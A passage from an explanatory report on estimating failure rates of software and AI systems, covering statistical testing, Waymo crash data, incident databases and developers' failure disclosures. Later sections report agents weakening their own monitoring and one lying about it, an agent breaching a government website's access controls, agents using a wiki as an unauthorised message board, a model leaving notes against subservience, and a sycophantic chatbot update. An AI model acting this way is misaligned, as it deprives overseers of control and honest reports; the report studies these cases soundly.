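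The cases also suggest looking for false assumptions in the requirements. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. In their view, most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, such as omissions or conditions that designers had handled badly. The driverless cars and MCAS both fit this more common pattern well. Even thorough tests of whether software meets its requirements would do little to reveal mistakes in the requirements themselves.

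Companies can often check an assumption about people without waiting for an accident. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times with cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings. Reviewing a modest sample could have shown how often operators looked away, including on uneventful trips.

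## Statistical testing: what runs without failure can show

An assessor could count a whole system's failures instead of predicting them, just as Uber could have counted how often its operators looked away. The hospital would run its prescribing service for a while, record every harmful error whatever its cause, and compare the total with its limit. The count would include errors that nobody had predicted, so a failure missing from the risk table would no longer distort the result.

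Statistical testing works well for common failures. Rare failures require a very large number of trials, and a failure is counted only if somebody recognises it.

### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital checks *n* prescriptions and finds no harmful errors. The true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because a system that sometimes fails can have a clean run by luck. If errors occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, an assessor asks how high *p* would have to be for a clean run to happen only 1 time in 20:

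(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 trials without failure is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish these possibilities. If people then use the system a million times a day, the test result is compatible with 1,000 failures a day.

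The hospital's limit is 10 harmful errors per 100,000 prescriptions, or 1 in 10,000, so it would need 30,000 prescriptions without a harmful error. Even a system with a true error rate of half the limit would achieve this only about 22 per cent of the time, because it would make 1.5 errors on average in 30,000 prescriptions. A single error raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then have to check about 47,000 prescriptions in total without finding a second.

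Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has worked perfectly so far is likely to go on doing so. They used Bayes' theorem to revise an observer's beliefs about the failure rate. For an observer who starts with no opinion about it, the chance of another *T* hours without failure, after *t* clean hours, is

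t / (t + T)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Applied to uses instead of hours, the formula gives a system with 3,000 failure-free trials about a 0.3 per cent chance of completing its next million uses without a failure.

An observer with good reasons for confidence would expect better, but most of that confidence has to come from outside the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers who run a system for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours essentially have to believe this before they start. A developer's past successes help only a little. If a method has produced ten reliable systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable.

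### Rates too low to test

The limit for catastrophic failures on an airliner, one in a billion flight hours, is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini. But NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

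Fixing errors during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on how one program's failure rate fell as its developers removed six bugs. The developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are rarer and each repair improves the system less.

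Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls to 16 days. The hospital's model is closer to this case than an aircraft's controls are, because it could produce a million test drafts fairly quickly. However, somebody has to decide whether each draft is right, and at a minute per draft, a doctor would need about nine years of full-time work. A second model could do the checking, but the result would then depend on which errors that model detected.

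The classic calculation for driverless cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate this kind of safety by test driving before they released the cars.

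By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But Waymo drove those miles after release, and the calculation applies only if the system stays the same and its record includes no deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

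Designers can also avoid depending on a failure rate that nobody can test. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower rate had to have separate protection. The hospital's limit is also 1 in 10,000, and a test of 30,000 prescriptions is difficult but possible.

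### Deciding what to count

In the earlier example, the hospital's true rate was 55 harmful errors per 100,000 prescriptions. Reviewers who recognised every error in 30,000 prescriptions would find about 16 or 17, and the system would clearly fail. If they looked only for doses outside the permitted range, they would find one or two. To count failures, an assessor needs a definition that lets reviewers recognise them, but doesn't need a list of their causes.

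Data from driverless cars can show how much the definition of failure matters, because there are several ways to define a crash. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites one based on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles.

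| Outcome counted | Waymo's miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to police | 7.1 million | 55% |
| Crash with any injury | 7.1 million | 80% |
| Claim for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% |
| Claim for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92% |
| Crash with any injury | 271.3 million | 82% |
| Crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 82% |
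| Crash that sets off an airbag in the Waymo car | 271.3 million | 95% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 95% |

Waymo does better than human drivers on every measure, but its crash rate ranges from 5 to 45 per cent of the human rate, depending on the measure. Not all the rows are comparable, because the periods and methods differ. But even within the earliest comparison, which covers the same cars over the same miles, the reduction was 55 or 80 per cent depending on the outcome counted.

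A count of all crashes would be the hardest to interpret. Companies have to report any driverless crash that causes property damage, however small. According to IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, many of these crashes fall below the $1,000 of damage at which human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Comparing all these reports with police records would therefore include minor damage by driverless cars but leave out similar damage by human drivers. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drove, as IIHS points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

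Researchers can correct for some of these differences, but the result then depends on the correction. American road-safety researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles. The rate for its own cars is 0.67, so the adjustment increases the estimated reduction from about 74 per cent to 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it probably understates its advantage on those measures.

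An assessor might also want to count only crashes that the car could have prevented. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. Leaving those out would improve Waymo's record, but a fair comparison would require sorting the human drivers' crashes in the same way. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, adds that a good overall rate can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. The outcomes in the table cover the blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut only where a crash resulted.

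Even with a fixed definition of failure, records of zero failures can leave very different failure rates possible. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries in each of three cities, which means it recorded no such crashes there. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on each city's crash rate at three divided by the miles driven, so the limit is higher in cities with fewer miles.

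| City | Miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer such crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, the upper bound is above the human rate, so the clean record there is too short to rule out a worse rate. The evidence is much stronger for all Waymo's cities together, where its cars had about three of these crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

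### Failures that have not happened yet

A total failure rate does not indicate whether the next failure will be of a familiar kind. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so it is now known as Good-Turing estimation. Suppose the hospital reviews 10,000 drafts and finds 40 faulty ones:

| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 22 |
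| Wrong drug | 9 |
| Wrong length of course | 5 |
| Four other types | Once each |

The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. Here it is 4/40, or 10 per cent. If we remove one of the 40 records at random, its type will be missing from the other 39 only if it is one of the four types that occurred once. The next failure relates to the 40 already seen in nearly the same way as the removed record relates to the other 39.

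Dividing by the number of drafts instead gives the rate of new types, 4 in 10,000, or 40 per 100,000. If the doctor missed a quarter of these failures, as with the missing first doses, the missed ones alone would use up the hospital's limit of 10 per 100,000. An assessor can therefore estimate the rate of failures that nobody has described. Cemri and colleagues' annotators stopped reading when they found no new kinds of problem. Good-Turing estimation improves on that rule because it estimates how much they might still be missing.

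But the estimate depends on how reviewers define the types. If they grouped the four single cases under "other", no type would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would fall to zero. If they split "wrong dose" into narrower types, it would probably rise. The estimate also does not measure how serious a new failure might be.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the different problem of predicting how often a known type of failure will occur when many more people use a model. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call the chance of an answer the request's elicitation probability. Measuring it lets them learn something from a request even if the model refused it in the test.

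Small chances can add up quickly. If users send 10,000 different requests, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent. A few requests are also much more dangerous than the rest, and a larger collection is more likely to include them. Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches, then for large *n*

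−log Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants. The researchers estimated the constants from the ten most dangerous requests in a small test.

Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous request in 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although no request in the test of 1,000 came close to that rate.

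The researchers tried this on models from Anthropic, where most of them worked, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent did. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

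The average error of these forecasts across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Jones and colleagues are generous in calling the forecasts "high-quality". A developer can use forecasts this rough to see that a harmful answer is likely to appear after release, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model meets a precise limit.

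In another experiment, the researchers predicted whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. When the small test had not produced such a choice, which is when a developer most needs a prediction, the average error was 0.14.

Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets of requests from the same source, and the large sets were at most 1,000 times bigger. They also had to choose each behaviour in advance and decide how to recognise it, often by looking for a particular phrase or keyword. Their method can therefore predict only the kinds of failure that someone has already specified.

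### When the bound does not hold

The rule of three applies to future use only if that use resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the test cases must be statistically representative, and that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In the hospital example, the model omits a larger first dose in 1 of every 500 drafts. A test of 3,000 ordinary drafts should contain about six omissions, and the chance of none is about 1 in 400. If the 3,000 drafts came from a ward where courses that need such a dose were a tenth as common, the chance of none would be 55 per cent. If none appeared, the hospital could calculate an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 for the omission rate, although the true rate across the hospital was 1 in 500.

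The system also has to stay the same. If the supplier updates the model after 3,000 clean drafts, the hospital can't simply carry on counting from 3,000. Even an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They see no way to be confident in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

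Waymo's published crash rates combine many versions of its software. Waymo says that dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring its cars' overall effect on road safety, but the combined rates are weaker evidence about the newest version, for which Waymo relies on separate checks before release.

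Finally, the bound assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail. Suppose one wording makes the hospital's model ignore a patient's allergy, and that wording would occur by chance once in a billion requests. Ordinary users would almost certainly never send it, but an attacker who discovered it could use it every time, and the failure rate on the attacker's requests would be close to 100 per cent.

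Testers can search for such inputs themselves. Jones and colleagues warn that testers may find inputs too rare to come up in practice, and may miss dangerous ones by searching in the wrong place. Their forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt to a model's answers.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

Testing safeguards separately and multiplying their miss rates requires fewer trials than testing them together, but only works if their misses are independent. Suppose two checkers each miss 1 faulty draft in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 of the time. By the rule of three, 300 faulty drafts caught without a miss would support each checker's rate, while showing the joint rate directly would take 30,000.

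Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses share a cause, such as an outdated guideline that both rely on. The joint rate has two parts:

shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

separate causes: 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008

The total is about 0.00108, or 1 in 900, nearly 11 times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third checker who relied on the same guideline would reduce the total only to about 1 in 1,000.

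Butler and Finelli point out that testing may not reveal whether versions of a program fail independently. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but in the example they do so once in 10 million. Testers who ran the versions for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure.

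In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases and compared the results with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

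Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed on two of those cases. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases. The shared faults that the researchers had found by then all involved students from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them.

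Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded that using several versions might be less reliable than the usual calculation suggested, not that it was useless. Littlewood and Strigini explain how even versions written in complete isolation can fail on the same inputs. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably one of the harder ones, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

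Language models have more in common than the students did, since developers often train them on similar text. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all of them got the same 160 wrong. If they had picked at random from the nine wrong answers, about 23 per cent would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these questions, but pairs of models also tended to share errors across the test.

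Choosing more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote could not identify which. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so the 87 per cent figure is clearer evidence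 of shared errors.

These figures can't be used directly in the calculation for the hospital's two checkers. They mostly measure whether models that are both wrong give the same answer, while the hospital needs to know how often both checkers approve a faulty draft. It could estimate this by planting errors, though staff can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Among 10,000 deliberately faulty drafts, independent checkers that each missed 1 in 100 would both miss about one, while checkers with the shared cause described above would both miss about 11.

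## Incident databases and developers' reports of AI failures

Patients and doctors can come across errors that the hospital's staff did not think to plant. If enough hospitals used drafting models, somebody would eventually notice a missing first dose and report it, and other hospitals could then add it to their own risk tables. Several organisations collect such reports about AI in use. The reports are a good way to find failures that analysts have overlooked, but they contain little information about how often a failure happens, and often little about why.

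### How an event becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public index of "harms or near harms" involving AI. People submit reports, mostly news articles and sometimes official documents, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,697 and report numbers had reached 7,977.

Because harm is the test, an event can qualify even if nothing broke. Two of that month's entries concern American police officers who used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a wife or lover. The cameras may have read every plate correctly. An engineer who checked the camera system part by part could easily have missed this danger, but one who drew on the database would have included misuse by authorised users in the risk assessment.

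Another entry is closer to the hospital example. In Australia, an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and writes the notes, added a false claim that a patient had used psychedelic mushrooms. The hospital's drafting model relies on patients' notes, so if software had invented something in them, a draft could match the notes and still be dangerous. None of the hospital's risk tables so far has included that failure.

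The missing first dose itself would probably never reach the database, because a journalist can't write about an omission that nobody noticed. The failure records that Li and colleagues collected from GitHub were similarly biased towards visible breakdowns.

Other collections use different criteria. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that separates "incidents", in which harm has occurred, from "hazards", in which it plausibly could. The monitor classes *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an incident because users lost data, and *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. An AI model wrote the monitor's explanation in both cases.

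Under the OECD's rule, a missing first dose would be a hazard if a nurse noticed it in time, and an incident if the nurse overlooked it and the patient was harmed. Wei and Heim, who study the design of AI incident reporting systems, use "incident" for events that caused or could have caused harm, so both cases would count. Two hospitals with identical software and errors could therefore report different numbers of incidents.

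### Rating the harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of events in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists the tracker's 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT adapted ten of the categories from a scheme by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

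A language model assigns the ratings based on the submitted reports. MIT says the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. That standard is reasonable but not necessarily high, given how often annotators disagreed in the studies of failure labels. MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

The lowest level, "negligible", needs particular care because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a news article about the false drug claim didn't mention whether the patient later received the wrong treatment, physical harm could be rated negligible either because there was none or because nobody checked.

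The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses from automation. Missing first doses could also cause this kind of harm. If each one delayed a patient's recovery by a day, thousands of patients could be affected without any single case being serious enough to report.

### Why counts are not rates

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, an incident record can supply a scenario and a consequence but not a probability. To calculate a failure rate, an assessor has to divide the number of failures by the number of uses, and incident databases contain no count of uses. They don't contain all the failures either. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

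recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

and only the left-hand side is known. Suppose a database held 12 reports of missing first doses. The table shows what they would imply under three sets of invented assumptions.

| Drafts written | Share of failures reported | Actual failures | Failures per 100,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 | 120 | 12 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 | 120 | 0.12 |
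| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 |

The hospital's limit is 10 per 100,000. The same 12 reports could come from software that is slightly over the limit, far below it or at 120 times the limit.

Trends in incident counts have the same problem. The AI Incident Database added 179 incident numbers between August and October 2026, according to Mills's *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (2026). Such a figure could rise because AI fails more often, more people use it or more people submit reports. Some new entries also concern old events. One of the police officers' cases dates from 2022, but its report entered the database in September 2026.

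Researchers can avoid the problem by sampling uses instead of collecting failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2 per cent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and in about 2 per cent an agent misrepresented its success. Each figure corresponds to roughly 170 sessions, enough to put the rate between about 1.7 and 2.3 per cent if the sessions were a random sample. But the researchers had to decide which behaviour to look for, whereas an incident database can include behaviour that nobody was looking for.

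### Asking businesses about failures

Surveys do have a denominator, but it is the number of businesses, not the number of uses. The British standards body BSI found in October 2026 that three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats the figure in one line, credited to a study called *The cost of AI failure*, but that line does not define failure. If respondents could count anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to a serious data breach, it would be surprising that a quarter of businesses reported none.

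Two other surveys from the same autumn defined the event more precisely. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a poll of executives in Europe and the Gulf. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) covers an eight-country survey commissioned by the software company Dataiku.

| Commissioned by | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
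|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | Businesses | An AI failure in the past year | 75% |
| IBM | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | An AI-related incident that reached the board or senior leaders in the past year | About 80% |
| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers | An AI agent that broke company policy and affected the business or its customers | 31% |

The Dataiku figure, which was 53 per cent in Britain alone, is the lowest, as expected from the narrowest definition. The IBM figure is harder to explain, because an incident that reaches the board sounds rarer than a failure of any kind. Large organisations use more AI, so more can go wrong, and an "AI-related incident" need not be a failure of the AI. All three sponsors sell services or software for managing AI, so they have a commercial interest in high figures.

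Even with a clear definition of failure, the share of businesses with at least one failure is a poor measure of reliability. If failures were independent and every business used AI 100,000 times a year, a failure rate of about 1 in 72,000 uses would be enough for three quarters of businesses to have at least one failure that year. With 1,000 uses a year, the rate would have to be about 1 in 720.

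Many respondents must also have answered from memory. AI Data Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* reported that, in BSI's 2025 research, 32 per cent of organisations had a process for logging problems with AI tools and 29 per cent had one for managing incidents. By October 2026, according to Mills, 47 per cent had a formal process for managing incidents. This increase should improve the records, but a business will also seem to have more failures once it starts logging them.

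### Working out the cause from outside

An engineer who reads about an incident usually wants to know what to fix. Aviation investigators have to publish findings about causes, but AI companies have had no comparable duty. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to infer technical causes from public reports, though they acknowledged that outsiders seldom know them exactly.

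Their annotators first identified the system's goal, such as translation, which was nearly always clear from the reports. They then looked up earlier incidents with the same goal and used these and their own expertise to infer what technology the system probably used. Finally, they chose the likely causes from the failures associated with that technology. They marked every label as "known" or "potential" and linked it to the passage that supported it.

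Pittaras and McGregor reported results for 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. Annotators assigned each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 technologies and 3.8 technical causes. They marked 51 per cent of these labels as only "potential". The share was probably higher for causes alone, because goals were easier to identify. If all the goals were "known", about 61 per cent of the technology and cause labels were "potential".

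An average of nearly four causes per incident may reflect accidents with several causes, like the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, but it may also show that annotators could not choose between explanations. The Australian news report on the AI scribe, for example, says both that such software does not always hear correctly and that the scribe made the claim up. Better speech recognition would help if the software misheard a word, but not if it heard correctly and invented the claim.

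Annotators using this method also tend to find familiar causes, because they use old incidents to interpret new ones. They can add new categories, but they have little reason to when a report contains few technical details. The OECD monitor's AI-generated notes state causes with less caution. The note on the deleted files attributes the loss to the model's "malfunction and misalignment" in interpreting instructions and permissions, although the note is based only on news coverage.

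### The update that users liked

Developers have evidence that outsiders lack, including training records and test results. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began to withdraw it on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

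OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including those on behaviour |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A launch test for sycophancy | There was none |

OpenAI's safety tests did not cover what its other tests missed, because they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The update measured well, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

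The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one of the update's changes was to train the model partly on such ratings. OpenAI believes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If people reward flattery, the ratings would both teach a model to flatter and make the result look like an improvement. The hospital's two checkers had a similar problem, because both relied on the same outdated guideline.

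OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its written description of how models should behave, discouraged it. However, no launch test measured it. The update failed by the Model Spec's standard, even though it succeeded by the standard of the users in the trial.

A fair judgement of whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers requires knowing how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI does not report. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. The tests deal with this failure, and letting concerns block a launch could help with failures that have no test yet, though it would also cause some false alarms.

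OpenAI has also described using AI models to look for unlisted failures in past ordinary conversations. The models find places where the user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT might have caused this, and group the results by theme. OpenAI found that conversations in which the mood declined were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec. Because the method starts from a symptom, it doesn't need a list of causes. But it would be poor at finding sycophancy, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood. It would also be poor at finding errors that users don't notice. A doctor who doesn't notice a missing first dose, for example, has no reason to become annoyed.

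### Failures that developers find months later

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its agents had done things nobody wanted. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc", and that researchers and journalists had sometimes reported incidents before OpenAI did. The new scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave cases out.

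In one of the first cases, a model in training left notes for its future self with instructions not to be subservient to humans. OpenAI counted 27 such notes, and one of its researchers called this relatively infrequent. Readers cannot calculate a rate from this count without the number of training runs.

OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or publish them. It added four cases that week, all from June, and had not noticed three of them until August or September. An assessor who counted known failures in July would have missed those three, so a developer's clean record may only mean that nobody has looked closely enough yet.

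An automatic grader that checks mainly whether answers are right can pass an agent that broke the rules. In one case, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second model graded the agent's work, marking some answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag the intrusion. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring.

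Legal reporting duties may not cover some important AI incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a European code that gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. OpenAI's agents had used a dormant German wiki as a message board without authorisation, which fits neither category well. A regulator who counted only reportable events could miss this incident, although it might matter a great deal to someone assessing whether people can control the agents.

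### When nobody knows the cause

Two more cases from October 2026 are particularly hard to classify. In both, agents working on OpenAI's software weakened the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that each agent considered whether to keep the safeguard, but took a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. The first had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and treated this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The second removed a monitor to make a program match the example it was copying, then falsely told the user that it had not.

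OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company was still trying to find out whether the agents had been overzealous or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off, the kind of monitoring gap that outside reviewers such as the evaluation group METR look for.

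The place of these cases in a failure taxonomy depends on how the taxonomy sorts failures.

| Sorted by | Class for the two cases |
|---|---|
| Symptom | Weakened monitoring, with a false statement in the second case |
| Harm | No reported harm |
| Cause | Unknown: over-persistence, a tendency to evade monitoring, or something else |

An assessor can classify both cases by symptom immediately and count any others like them. Sorting by harm would put them in the lowest class, beside events that never mattered. To sort by cause, the assessor has to guess the cause or wait until it is known. Adding an "unknown" class would avoid this, but it would group the cases with every other unexplained event, including some unrelated to monitoring.

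Avižienis and colleagues allow a fault to be a hypothesised cause, so an assessor could enter over-persistence as a provisional fault. Once the label is in a table, however, readers may mistake it for a finding. It would be safer to record the symptom as the class and list the possible causes separately, with the evidence for each.

Developers can often choose a first safeguard from the symptom alone. OpenAI is working to make it harder for models to disable monitoring, which should help whatever the agents' reasons were. Similarly, the beam-stopping circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 did not depend on knowing the cause of a malfunction.

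Predicting how often the failure will happen again is harder without knowing its cause. If the agents were over-persistent, the risk should be highest where a task conflicts with the monitoring, and clearer instructions might prevent many repeats. If they tend to evade monitoring, more capable agents might evade it more successfully, and the cases OpenAI knows about could be mainly failed attempts. OpenAI is developing tests for this tendency.

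## Risk assessments of frontier AI models

OpenAI did not know why its agents had weakened their monitoring, but it still had to decide whether to keep running them. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, face similar decisions with every release, and some publish risk assessments to support those decisions. An assessor can't list every use of such a model, let alone every way it could fail, so the assessor must first choose which failures to consider.

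### Which failures the assessments cover

The published assessments mostly concern catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers risks from automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, focuses on "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its control. The California law SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

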